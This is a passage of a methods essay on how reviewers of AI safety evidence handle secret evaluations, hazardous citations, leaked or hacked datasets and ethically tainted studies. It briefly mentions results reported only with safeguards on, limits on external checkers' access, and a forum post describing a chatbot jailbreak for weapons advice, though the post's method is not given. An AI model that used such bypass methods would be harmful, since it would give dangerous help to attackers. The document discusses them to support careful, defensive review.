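System cards often give scores and a conclusion but omit basic information about methods, an omission McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticize in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. For example, OpenAI rewrote a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols so that its o3 model had to answer in its own words. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't compare the new scores with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed. Some developers have also reported results only for a model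 with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Developers deliberately leave some details of their tests out of public reports. Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its tests, but not sensitive details. Several developers share much more with chosen outsiders, such as government AI institutes, than with the public, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard.

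STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about tests that use fixed sets of chemical or biological questions. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The table gives some of the main requirements. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements and not part of the standard.

| What the developer should report | What a reader can learn from it | Danger of publishing it |
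|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Whether safeguards hid what the model can do | Very low |
| The number of questions and how the developer marked the answers | Whether the score could be luck or generous marking | Very low |
| How well people did on the same questions, or why no comparison makes sense | Whether a score of 60% is alarming | Low |
| Which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability | Whether the developer moved the goalposts | Low |
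| Any notable disagreement about what the results mean | Whether the conclusion was controversial inside the company | Low |
| An example question with an answer | Whether the test has anything to do with weapons | High, unless the example is harmless |
| How the testers got the model to do its best | Whether they tried hard enough | Possibly high |

Most of what a sceptical reader needs is safe to publish. A developer can cite the danger of weapons as a reason to withhold its test questions, but hardly as a reason to withhold how many there were. If a system card also omits details that are safe to publish, reviewers should treat this as ordinary poor reporting and trust the result less.

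STREAM's first version doesn't cover cyber tests, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. The owner of a vulnerable program can often fix a flaw that an AI model found, which makes the details much less useful to an attacker, but there is no similarly quick fix for biological hazards. On the other hand, a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software, as Lewis and colleagues note, whereas most dangerous biology also takes equipment and practice. Carelessly publishing a cyber result could therefore lead to harm sooner, and from more people, than publishing a biological one.

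### The price of secrecy

Readers can't check a claim if the evidence is secret, and developers have a commercial interest in what readers believe. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give dangerous help with a weapon, and the developer announces that the model passed a secret test. A good test would pass 10% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, while a worthless test would pass every model. The official's estimate should fall to about 3% if the test was good but stay at 20% if it was worthless, and the official can't tell which it was because the test is secret.

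If the official knew that the test was good, her estimate would fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

or just under 3%. If she knew that it was worthless, her estimate would stay at 20%. If she thinks that the two are equally likely, it falls only to about 13%. In this example, an expert who examined the secret test and confirmed that it was good would do more to reassure the official than the developer's announcement did, and wouldn't have to reveal a single question.

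Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being corrected. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 report of a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. The researchers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because nobody had a treatment for it. Their motive was responsible, but few other laboratories could then work on a treatment. When other laboratories got samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Had the researchers shared the sequence more widely, others might have discovered this sooner. Until then, anyone who cited the report in a review would have repeated a frightening claim they could not check.

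### Ways to check a secret result

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement alongside the results. This takes little effort and would supply the confirmation missing in the official's case. The statement's value depends on the body's independence. OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer could do the same to the checkers of a biological test. A useful statement would therefore include what the checkers saw, who chose and paid them, and whether they were free to disagree in public.

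A review written for a government could put hazardous details in a confidential annex. The H5N1 board wanted something like this but found nobody to run it. Someone has to decide who may read the annex, verify readers' identities and keep the file secure. A few academics writing a review can hardly do this alone, but they could ask a government institute to hold the annex. The public version should mention that the annex exists and who has read it, or readers may think the reviewer had no further evidence.

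Staged release means publishing the main finding at once and the details later. It suits software flaws, because researchers can withhold the details until the owner has fixed the program. For biology, a fixed delay could backfire. Lewis and colleagues warn that information can become more dangerous with time, for instance when the technique needed to misuse it gets much cheaper. Tying the release to a condition, such as the arrival of a treatment, would be safer than setting a date.

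Deleting the dangerous entries from a hazardous study's data is the easiest precaution, but it may not make the rest safe to republish. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) tested ways of making chemical data safer to share. When they removed the sensitive entries, a machine-learning model trained on the rest could still make predictions about the missing region. Adding random errors to the sensitive entries worked better because it made the model's predictions there less accurate, though they would also be less accurate for a toxicologist with a good reason to use them.

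### A test for citations

A dangerous finding has usually been published by the time reviewers consider citing it, so they are deciding only whether to direct readers to it. A good test is whether the citation would make harmful detail easier to find than it already is. Lewis and colleagues suggest a similar standard for information itself, which they consider high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm someone could do with what is already widely available.

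The novice biology trial can clearly be cited. Its tasks were harmless, a board had considered the dangers, and anyone interested can find it in a minute. The H5N1 papers can be cited too, because they are among the best-known papers in virology. But suppose a reviewer finds a forum post, read by 40 people, that gives a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. The post is public, but a link in a widely read review could bring it thousands of new readers. She should report that the weakness exists, tell the developer, and leave the link out of the published version. Her editor or an AI institute could confirm that the post exists, which would partly make up for the missing citation.

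As this example shows, a detail can be public and still be hard to find. A citation saves readers the work of finding it and recognizing that it is worth reading, which people often overlook when they defend a citation by saying that the information is "already out there". This help matters more to novices than to experts. Hiding a finding from a well-funded state laboratory achieves little, because the laboratory can rediscover most things a review might mention, but even an easy discovery may be an obstacle for many unskilled attackers. Since the main worry about chatbots is that they will help people with little training, a reviewer of AI evidence should usually have the unskilled attacker in mind.

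A review can also fail the test even when each of its citations passes. Suppose five papers each describe one obstacle to a dangerous project and how to overcome it. All five are easy to find, but few people would know that they belong together. A systematic review that listed them in order, with a note on how well each method works, would spare an attacker the literature search. The reviewer can avoid this by citing the papers for their conclusions about risk and organising them differently, for example by date or type of study.

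A reviewer may sometimes be right to include a citation that fails the test, because some defenders need the detail and may have no other way to learn of it. She has to ask whether the citation would help them more than it would help attackers, and whether she could reach them privately. A flaw in one company's filter mostly concerns that company, so she can write to its security team. But if thousands of hospitals or software developers need the warning, a message to them all will probably leak, so she may do best to publish the warning and the remedy without the method of attack.

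## May a review use leaked, scraped or withdrawn data?

Copying leaked messages can again expose the people who wrote them, whereas citing the Dachau freezing experiments doesn't repeat what was done to the prisoners. Someone could steal the new copy, and a new analysis may connect a message with its author. In 2015, hackers stole the user records of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, and the records ended up online. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to expose users led to broken relationships, suicide, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality. The hackers are most to blame, but anyone who makes such records easier to search adds to the danger.

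Quoting a percentage from a published paper usually exposes nobody, but opening, linking to or sharing the underlying data is risky. Even viewing some material does harm, since each viewing of an image of child abuse counts as further abuse of the victim.

### What the guidance requires

In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20 papers that used data from hacks, insiders' leaks or accidental disclosures. The data included stolen passwords, criminals' forum messages and the Panama Papers. Of the 28 papers in their summary, 24 didn't mention an ethics committee. Two had approval, but only because the researchers had also surveyed participants or done similar work with them. Another two were exempt, one partly because its data supposedly identified nobody, although the data probably included email addresses.

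Thomas and colleagues also collected the reasons researchers gave for using such data. A common one was that others had already published work on the same data, which is a poor reason because the earlier work may have been unethical too. A better one was that criminals already use the data. Attackers guess passwords from leaked lists, for example, so researchers who study the same lists can help websites defend themselves.

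Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, are stricter. They regard research on hacked data as ethically problematic even when it is lawful, and would allow it only as an exception. Ienca listed six conditions for such research in an interview with ETH News. EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* adds that researchers should preserve informed consent where possible. Waldek and colleagues applied Ienca and Vayena's criteria to data hacked from two websites used by the far right.

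| Condition | Thomas and colleagues | Ienca and Vayena | What Waldek and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Research should serve the public interest, and authors should report harms as well as benefits | The scientific and social benefit must be high | Argued that the research could help prevent violence |
| No alternative | Need can justify use if the benefit is large enough and nobody suffers further harm | Researchers must have no other way to reach their goal | Argued that no other source could replace the data |
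| Consent | Usually impossible, so an ethics committee should protect the people in the data | Preserve it where possible | Obtained a waiver |
| Privacy | Store data securely, don't re-identify anyone, and control sharing | Anonymise even data that are already public, and put nobody at greater risk | Committed to replacing usernames and avoiding quotations |
| Origin | Explain how the data were obtained | Disclose the source and its background | Named the hacked sites and the group that supplied the Gab data |
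| Ethics committee | Ask whenever the research could harm people | Always ask | Got approval from their university's committee |

The main difference is that Ienca and Vayena make the lack of an alternative a condition for every project, while Thomas and colleagues treat it as one possible justification among several. The stricter version suits a review because its author can usually cite what others have found without using the files.

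Poor and Davidson reached a similar conclusion after hackers published the entire database of Patreon, a crowdfunding website, in 2015. They were already studying Patreon with incomplete data from its public pages, and the stolen database would have filled the gaps. But they could do their research without it ("we want this data but we don't need it", as quoted by Waldek and colleagues), and it mixed public information with private messages.

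The way data became public also affects how far a reviewer can trust them. A thief may publish only the most embarrassing files, and a criminal may clean up a program before leaking it. Thomas and colleagues describe a study of hacking tools in which the researchers admitted that the leak had biased their analysis, partly because someone had removed the code's obfuscation. Researchers can sometimes detect what a hacker changed, but omissions are harder to detect.

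### The hacked far-right websites

Iron March was a neo-fascist discussion board that went offline in 2017. Two years later, someone published its whole database, which covers more than 1,500 accounts. Data taken in 2021 from Gab, a social network with little moderation, contain over 40 million posts, some of them private. Waldek and colleagues wanted to find out which online behaviour distinguishes extremists who become violent from those who only share violent ideas.

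The researchers argued that asking for consent would do more harm than good. To ask, they would have had to identify the users, which could shame people who had since left the movement and expose the researchers to harassment. They added that the data were irreplaceable, because Gab now blocks automated collection and people on Iron March wrote as if nobody were watching. They planned to look for patterns across the data instead of studying individuals, and to limit how long each researcher spent reading it. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, though they admitted that someone might still identify the users.

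This judgement seems right, but part of the argument for it is weak. Waldek and colleagues say that users would be unlikely to agree to research that opposes their aims. That can't justify going ahead without consent, because the point of asking is to let people refuse. A better justification is that some of these users threaten other people, who have a claim to protection. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because the project tests a hypothesis on an earlier team's datasets, which would confirm that team's results less strongly than a study of different extremists would.

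### Is it enough that the data are public?

The usual defence of research on leaked data is that anyone can already read them:

1. The data are already available to everyone.
2. Reading what everyone can read takes no further privacy from anybody.
3. Journalists use such data without asking the people in them.
4. So researchers may use them too.

The Research Whisperer's *Ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) quotes three researchers who defended their use of the Ashley Madison data by saying lawyers had told them they could use it just as the press does. Similar reasoning appears in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of whether AI systems leak the documents they draw on. It uses emails from the energy company Enron, which a federal regulator made public. Its researchers didn't consult an ethics committee because the study had no participants and used only public data.

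The second premise is the weakest. In 2016, two Danish graduate students collected profiles from the dating site OkCupid and published them in a single file that included usernames, ages, locations and sexual preferences. They told critics that the information was already public. But it is much easier to search a file for a neighbour or an employee than to find the same person by browsing a dating site. Researchers can also combine public records to learn things that no single record reveals.

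The comparison with journalists doesn't help much either. A newspaper can defend exposing a politician's tax evasion, but that defence doesn't justify exposing everyone else in the file. The lawyers' advice also covered only what the law allows. Responsible Data quotes danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, as saying that researchers can't call their work ethical simply because they could get the data.

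The argument that the data is already public has some force when the new use adds almost no exposure. The Enron researchers used the recovered emails only for counting, and masked the names and contact details in their examples. People have studied these emails for years, so one more count is unlikely to hurt anyone. Public availability can reduce the harm a careful researcher might add, but it doesn't show that the people in the data agreed to anything.

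People's consent depends on who receives their information and why. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey built on this idea, in which each participant judged 30 invented situations where someone obtains ChatGPT conversations. The recipient might be an insurance company or a university researcher, and the purpose might be advertising or studying the risks of AI. Someone could reasonably accept one of these situations and refuse another, even if the conversations were the same.

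Even people who publish deliberately don't agree to every use of their work. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) used the published writings of two well-known scholars to make a language model reason like them. Senior academics judged the resulting chatbots to work at or above the level of an Australian senior lecturer. The method needs no help from the scholars, and Deng and Liu call for rules on consent and payment before universities deploy such systems.

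Scholars publish their work for others to read and criticise, but that doesn't obviously give others permission to build a substitute for them. If Deng and Liu didn't ask the two scholars for permission, the wrong would be imitating them, rather than revealing secrets. Calling them "Scholar A" and "Scholar B" protects them only partly, because the paper describes their field and ways of arguing. Citing the result as a warning in a review adds little to any wrong, though distributing the chatbots would add a good deal.

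### Shared chatbot conversations

Most chatbot companies let users share a conversation by creating a copy at its own web address. Users typically send these links to one person or a small group, according to Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026), but the links have made a great many conversations public.

In 2025, OpenAI briefly let users make shared ChatGPT conversations visible to search engines. Users had to opt in and saw a warning, yet Google indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed the feature because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* then reported that a researcher had collected a far larger set, including confidential contracts and people's worries about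 their relationships.

Removing the conversations from search results didn't remove every copy. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reproduces an article reporting that nearly 50,000 had disappeared from Google's index but people could still find them elsewhere. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, held more than 130,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. In July 2026, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results, and many of the links still worked when Fortune reported on them.

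Journalists and researchers have used these conversations as evidence. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* summarises a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 of them from the Internet Archive, which found that people overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship, not help with work. The sample includes only conversations people chose to share. An employee who asks ChatGPT to tidy a spreadsheet has little reason to send anyone a link, so the sample probably makes personal conversations look more common than they are.

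Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from public links for *ShareChat*. They had an ethics committee's approval, removed identifying details and limited the data to research use. They also treat sharing as voluntary, and each user did create a link. But OpenAI's explanation suggests some users didn't understand what they were doing, and sending a link to a friend isn't consent to a permanent research collection. If a user later deletes her link, the researchers still have their copy.

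Sharing a link is still much closer to consent than having one's messages stolen. A reviewer can cite the totals from *ShareChat* with a sentence about how the conversations were collected. If she wants to read conversations herself, she should first look for a collection whose users agreed to research, such as WildChat, a large set of ChatGPT conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses both collections and warns that differences between them could come from how they were collected as well as from the chatbots.

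Researchers can also ask people to donate their conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan contributed their complete ChatGPT histories after software on their own devices had removed names and contact details. The researchers decided not to publish the data because several years of life events can identify someone even without a name. Instead, other academics can apply to use part of the data under an agreement that forbids re-identification. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people were paid to share, including conversations about health and money. People with the most to hide may refuse to take part in either kind of study, as is their right.

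### Datasets that someone has withdrawn

Withdrawing a dataset rarely makes it disappear. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan described in 2021 how researchers kept using datasets of face photographs after the creators had withdrawn them. The hacked Iron March database is also still easy to find, although the Internet Archive removed its copy.

A reviewer should find out why a dataset was withdrawn. If it contained errors, she should distrust results based on it, including old ones. If people had never consented, the old results may still be accurate, and quoting them exposes nobody, but downloading a surviving copy defeats the purpose of the withdrawal. If the data was withdrawn because of a dispute between companies, she may learn little from that about the people in it. The website that hosted the students' OkCupid file removed it after OkCupid made a copyright claim. But two other researchers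 had OkCupid's permission to use its data, which was not the same as its users' consent, and users' identifiable records stayed online until critics persuaded the researchers to redact them in 2021.

Some researchers now make withdrawals easier to respect. WildChat has removed users who asked to leave, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses the latest version. The paper links conversations that seem to come from the same person, which makes that person easier to identify, so it releases only reference numbers and its own labels. Anyone who wants the text has to get it from WildChat's current release, so users who have left won't reappear in the new dataset. This only works if researchers don't keep old copies of WildChat.

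Withdrawals also make results harder to reproduce. If the people with the most distressing conversations are the most likely to withdraw their data, a later analysis will find fewer such conversations, even if the first analysis was accurate. A reviewer who compares analyses of the same dataset should report which version each one used.

### An archive of conversations with suicidal users

Suppose a thief copies conversations from an AI company's servers and posts them online. A researcher finds 2,000 in which a user talks about suicide, and reports that the chatbot responded dangerously in 340 of them, or 17%. In scripted tests, where researchers pretend to be suicidal, it responds dangerously 3% of the time. The leaked conversations are a reviewer's only evidence of how the chatbot treats real suicidal users.

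The reviewer can normally read and quote the researcher's paper without legal trouble. Downloading the archive is riskier. Ienca told ETH News that some countries might treat it as possessing stolen property, though he knew of no scientist who had been charged. Thomas and colleagues point out that the laws of several countries may apply, including those where the users live and where the company stored the data. European data protection law makes some allowance for research in the public interest if researchers use safeguards such as encryption and collect only what they need. The reviewer should get legal advice before downloading anything.

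Removing names would not protect these users. Suppose one of them mentions that she is a nurse in a town of 20,000, has twins and lost her husband in the spring. Few nurses in the town would have twins, and she may be the only one of them who was recently widowed. Her colleagues could recognise her and learn that she had considered suicide, which she may have told nobody but the chatbot.

Scripted tests are a poor substitute for the archive because real users may hint at suicide over several hours, while scripted ones usually mention it directly. Donated chat histories would be better, but people in the worst crises may not volunteer theirs, and those who died can't. The best alternative would be for the company to let an independent body examine a random sample of its records on its own servers, so that nobody has to make another copy. If the company refuses, the reviewer should report the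 refusal, and the case for using the archive becomes stronger.

**Benefit.** The finding could matter a great deal. If 100,000 suicidal users talk to the chatbot each year, a rate of 17% would mean 17,000 dangerous responses, compared with 3,000 at the rate in the scripted tests. A regulator might order changes in one case and not in the other. But the 17% depends on what the thief chose to publish. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the thief posted every dangerous response but only a quarter of the others to embarrass the company. The rate in the archive would then be

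5 ÷ (5 + 0.25 × 95) ≈ 0.17

If the conversations are genuine, the archive is therefore good evidence that the chatbot sometimes responds dangerously to real people, but weak evidence of how often it does so.

Anyone who reanalysed the archive would need an ethics committee's approval and a secure computer. Software could pick out the relevant conversations so that nobody has to read the rest. The researchers should publish only totals, because anyone with a copy of the archive could search it for quoted words. They should also get support for themselves and delete their copy when they finish.

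Researchers would also need a plan for what to do if they find someone who is in danger now. De-identification protects users, but it also prevents researchers from helping them. Waldek and colleagues planned to report threats to public safety to the police, but sending police to a suicidal person's home could make things worse. Researchers could agree with the company beforehand to pass on the reference number of an urgent conversation, so that staff trained in crisis support can contact the user.

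Asking every user for permission would mean telling vulnerable people that a stranger had read their conversations. The researchers could instead work through a charity to consult people who have survived a suicidal crisis. Some may want the company's failures exposed, while others may be horrified by the idea.

Given all this, the reviewer could treat the five acts described at the beginning as follows:

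| Act | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the study | Yes | Readers should know that it exists, but she shouldn't say where to find the archive |
| Cite the 17% | Yes | She should state that the data were stolen and that the thief may have chosen which conversations to post |
| Include it in an average | No | Nobody knows how the thief selected the conversations |
| Reanalyse the conversations | Only as a last resort | The company has refused an independent audit, and an ethics committee has approved the plan and its safeguards |
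| Republish the conversations | No | Removing names isn't enough, and other researchers can work from the totals and the rules for judging responses |

Before citing the paper, the reviewer should check whether it quotes users or links to the archive. If it does, she can ask the journal to remove those passages and, until that happens, describe the paper without linking to it. If the company later allows an audit, she should use the audit's figure instead, because it would come from a random sample and wouldn't require anyone to open the stolen files.

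## How should a review decide, and how should it report its decision?

A reviewer can spend days considering one leaked archive, but a review may cover 200 studies, so she needs a procedure that she can apply to all of them and that readers can check. Medical reviewers have worked on this problem for two decades, and some of their rules have excluded far more than they should.

### Ethics checks in medical reviews

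Weingarten, Paul and Leibovici (2004), in *Assessing ethics of trials in systematic reviews*, proposed that systematic reviews of experiments on people should record how ethical each trial was. They cited a check of 37 consecutive studies in paediatric journals. Thirty did not report whether anyone had obtained informed consent, and 24 did not report whether an ethics committee had approved the work. Weingarten and his coauthors hoped that recording ethical details would raise standards and help reviewers notice the rare study so unethical that they might doubt whether to use it. They left open what to do with such a study, because opinions differ, but wanted reviewers to make a conscious decision and tell readers about it.

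Some reviewers now report the ethics approval of the studies they include. *Are Pre‐Hospitalization ECG Abnormalities Associated With Increased Mortality in COVID‐19 Patients?*, a review of eight studies, lists the source of each study's ethics approval in the same table as the study's other characteristics. But *The efficacy of a rubber bristles interdental cleaner*, a dental review, notes that reviewers seldom assess ethics and still debate whether ethics belongs in a quality assessment.

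When a paper doesn't mention consent, it is hard to tell whether the researchers never asked for it or asked but didn't report it because the journal didn't require them to. *Do Editorial Policies Support Ethical Research?* found that fewer than one in five psychiatry journals required authors to report on consent or ethics review in the manuscript.

Weber, Pscheidl and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of ethics approval as part of a research integrity assessment*, tested a strict rule on 188 COVID-19 trials already used by other reviewers. A trial passed only if its authors stated that a committee had approved it, named the committee, gave an approval number and confirmed that participants had consented. The committee also had to be officially recognised in its country. If anything was missing, the trial was ineligible until someone cleared the matter up.

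Only 78 trials passed at first. Weber and colleagues contacted the research teams behind 95 others, heard back from 25, and could then pass another 21. That left 89 trials, or 47%, ineligible. The most common problem was a missing approval number, which affected 62 of them. Weber and colleagues found no trial that had definitely gone ahead without approval or consent. Following the rule would have excluded almost half the evidence on treatments for a deadly disease, mostly because of incomplete paperwork. Weber and colleagues recommend checking ethics approval but keeping the unclear trials and running a sensitivity analysis.

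The missing paperwork wasn't concentrated in countries with weak oversight. Of the 24 trials that ran only in North America, 17 were still unclear at the end. But the test of official recognition counted against some countries. Two trials from Iraq and one from Russia could not pass because nobody could find a register to check their committees against. Bero (2025), in *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*, warns that some methods for detecting untrustworthy studies are inequitable because they focus on where a researcher works instead of the study.

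*Decision-Making Process in Female Genital Mutilation* (Alradie-Mohamed, Kabir and Arafat, 2020) assessed 23 studies of how families decide whether to have a daughter cut. It excluded six, three of them only because the papers lacked information about consent, confidentiality and ethics approval. The review rightly gives its reasons and cites the excluded papers, so readers can look them up and disagree. But the exclusions removed the answers of the people the ethics requirement was meant to protect, and writing to the papers' authors might have settled whether the studies met it.

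A newer tool, INSPECT-SR, is instead meant to find trials whose data reviewers shouldn't trust. Researchers at the University of Manchester and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, developed it. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, describe 21 checks, such as whether a journal has retracted the trial. They tell reviewers to exclude trials that raise serious concerns and to run a sensitivity analysis on those that raise some concerns.

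Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* explains that INSPECT-SR focuses on whether trial data are trustworthy, so it can help a reviewer catch an invented trial. Five of its checks deal with conduct, governance and transparency, and Weber and colleagues, two of whom also worked on INSPECT-SR, mention ethics among the checks discussed during its development. But researchers who treated people badly and reported it honestly might pass most of the checks, and a bad answer on one check does not automatically count as a serious concern. A reviewer who uses INSPECT-SR therefore still has to assess separately whether anyone was wronged.

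Reviewers who suspect something is wrong often keep it to themselves. Relias Media's *Research Misconduct Rarely Reported by Authors of Systematic Reviews* summarises a study by Elia and colleagues of 118 systematic reviews published in 2013. Reviewers suspected misconduct in seven of the reviews but reported it explicitly in only two. Seven is a small number, and Elia and colleagues looked at faults such as unpublished results, not at harm to participants. But accusing a colleague is probably harder than quietly leaving a study out. A reviewer can make reporting easier by stating what is on record, for example that the researchers did not ask participants for consent, without judging their character.

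### What security researchers would do

Computer-security researchers also disagree about what to do with unethical work that is already finished. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 of them. Many thought that conferences shouldn't publish research that was unethical and potentially harmful, and one would reject such a paper instantly. Some worried that publishing it would set a precedent. Others said that rejection comes too late to prevent the harm and that people can learn from a published mistake. One wanted a public signal of disapproval that would punish ignorance less harshly than malice.

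The participants agreed that a paper should stay unpublished if publishing it would itself cause harm, for instance by revealing confidential information. Many accepted that older papers don't meet current standards. One saw no point in removing them unless somebody was still being victimised. All 24 had agreed to be interviewed about ethics, so they may care about it more than most of their colleagues.

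Two of their complaints are useful for designing a review procedure. One participant said that some colleagues would consider it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but ethical to breach China's national one, while insisting that ethics is clear-cut. Another said a reviewer had criticised their study after wrongly assuming that students at the participant's university shared rooms. A reviewer can avoid the first mistake by setting her rule in advance, and the second by checking the facts before she judges.

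### A procedure in eight steps

The table gives a procedure for reviews of AI safety evidence. Published guidance supports some of the steps, and others rest on the earlier arguments about deterrence, complicity and the value of evidence. A reader who rejects those arguments can also reject the steps that depend on them.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the rule | Decides which wrongs will affect how she uses a study, before she sees any results | Adapted from guidance: Wilkinson and colleagues want trials checked before anyone extracts their data |
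| 2. Establish the facts and the wrong | Finds out what the researchers did and to whom, then grades it | Guidance for finding the facts (Weingarten and colleagues, Weber and colleagues); argument for the grades |
| 3. Test reliability | Asks whether the methods give good reason to believe the finding | Guidance (AMA, Wilkinson and colleagues) |
| 4. Look for a substitute | Searches for ethical research that answers the same question | Guidance (AMA) |
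| 5. Ask whether it matters | Checks whether any conclusion would change without the study | Guidance for sensitivity analysis (Weber and colleagues); argument for using it to decide |
| 6. Weigh further harm | Considers the people in the data, future victims and anyone a dangerous detail could hurt | Mostly argument, with guidance on privacy for hacked data |
| 7. Choose the least harmful act | Picks the use that adds least harm and still tells readers what they need | Argument |
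| 8. Record the reasons | Publishes the decision and any disagreement about it | Guidance (Weingarten and colleagues, AMA) |

A review's rule for handling ethically tainted studies can be short. For a review of AI persuasion, it might read: "We will record whether the people in each study knew about it and agreed to take part. If we can't tell, we will keep the study and repeat our analysis without it. If researchers deceived people who had not agreed, we will leave the study out of our averages and describe it separately if it answers a question that no other study does." The reviewer should publish the rule with her search method.

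A reviewer often knows the results of a famous study before she starts. She can ask a colleague from another field to grade how serious the wrong was from a description of the methods with the results removed. She can also ask herself whether she would give the same grade if the study had found the opposite.

**Establishing the facts.** The COVID-19 trials show why the reviewer should distinguish "no consent" from "consent not reported". This distinction is even more important in computing. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read 1,154 security papers from 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Most of these papers dealt with matters such as proofs and system designs and had no human subjects, but only 64 of the 116 papers that did involve human subjects mentioned informed consent. A company may also have had no duty to consult an ethics committee. When a paper is unclear, the reviewer should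 write to its authors and, if possible without causing distress, to the people affected.

Assessing every study in full takes time. People who tested INSPECT-SR needed a median of 45 minutes for each trial, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers assess each trial independently. At that rate, 200 studies would take 300 hours of reviewers' time. A small team could instead ask three quick questions about every study: whether the people in it knew about it, whether it affected anyone outside it, and whether its details could help someone do harm. Only studies that raise a concern would go through the remaining steps.

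A reviewer has little reason to rely on a finding if it is unreliable, if an ethical study would serve as well, or if no conclusion depends on it. In any of these cases, she can stop there and record why. In a review without calculations, she can test whether a finding matters by deleting it from her draft and seeing whether she has to rewrite any sentence of the summary.

She also has to apply these tests separately to each claim she wants to make, because one study may support several claims, and ethical research may replace it for only some of them.

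**Weighing further harm.** When a finding is reliable, irreplaceable and important, using it is usually justified, provided that the reviewer tells readers about the wrong and the use doesn't put anyone in new danger. The main exception, discussed earlier, is a continuing wrong that a citation would reward, though even then the reviewer should pass on a warning of danger.

How much of a study a reviewer needs to report depends on the decision her readers face. An official who wants to know whether something can happen may need only a sentence saying that it did. One who has to compare a risk with a threshold needs an estimate of that risk and its uncertainty.

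**Recording the reasons.** If two reviewers disagree, they should publish both views instead of a compromise that neither of them holds.

### Ways to report a study

A reviewer who has decided how far to rely on a study can report it in several ways, some of which she can combine.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the study and log the reason | Gives the researchers no support and lets readers see the rule at work | Readers lose the finding | The finding is unreliable or replaceable, or using it would reward a continuing wrong |
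| Mention it through news coverage | Adds nothing to the researchers' citation count and avoids linking to harmful material | News reports often omit uncertainty and contain mistakes | The original exposes private people |
| Cite it with an ethics notice | Readers learn the finding and the wrong together | Others may repeat the finding without the notice | The finding matters and the original is safe to read |
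| Present it separately | Keeps the result out of the average | A separate box can make the result look more important than it is | The wrong is serious, or the study measures something different |
| Include it and run a sensitivity analysis | Uses all the evidence and shows how much depends on the study | The combined figure may circulate without its explanation | The wrong is minor or the record unclear |
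| Summarise it without detail | Warns readers without instructing attackers | Readers can't check everything | The finding is dangerous |

A reviewer who leaves an excluded study's result out of the log avoids spreading a finding she has refused to use, but readers then can't tell whether the exclusion made a risk look smaller. She could leave out the figure but still state whether including the study would have changed a conclusion, and in which direction. In the earlier pooling example, she would write that including the tainted study would have raised the average above the official's threshold.

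It's unclear how much a critical mention limits a study's influence. Bero cites research showing that studies receive fewer citations after a systematic review rates them at high risk of bias. But *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, which looked for authors with several retractions among the studies in Cochrane reviews, argues that including papers by such authors increased the papers' reach even when the reviewers had rated them very low quality. Both could be true, since specialists may read the rating while other readers see only that a respected review used the study. A notice will probably work better next to the finding than in an appendix.

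The evidence on citations concerns unreliable studies, and readers may respond differently to a sound study that was conducted unethically. A notice about ethics may reduce citations less than a notice about bias, because readers have no further use for a result that is probably false but may still want to quote one that is true.

### The Facebook study and a model notice

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 of its users saw. Some saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. Researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published the result in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. They counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

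After a public outcry, the journal's editors published an expression of concern the next month but did not retract the paper. They quoted the researchers' explanation that Cornell's ethics committee had considered the experiment outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The editors noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but they were concerned that Facebook's practices might have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out.

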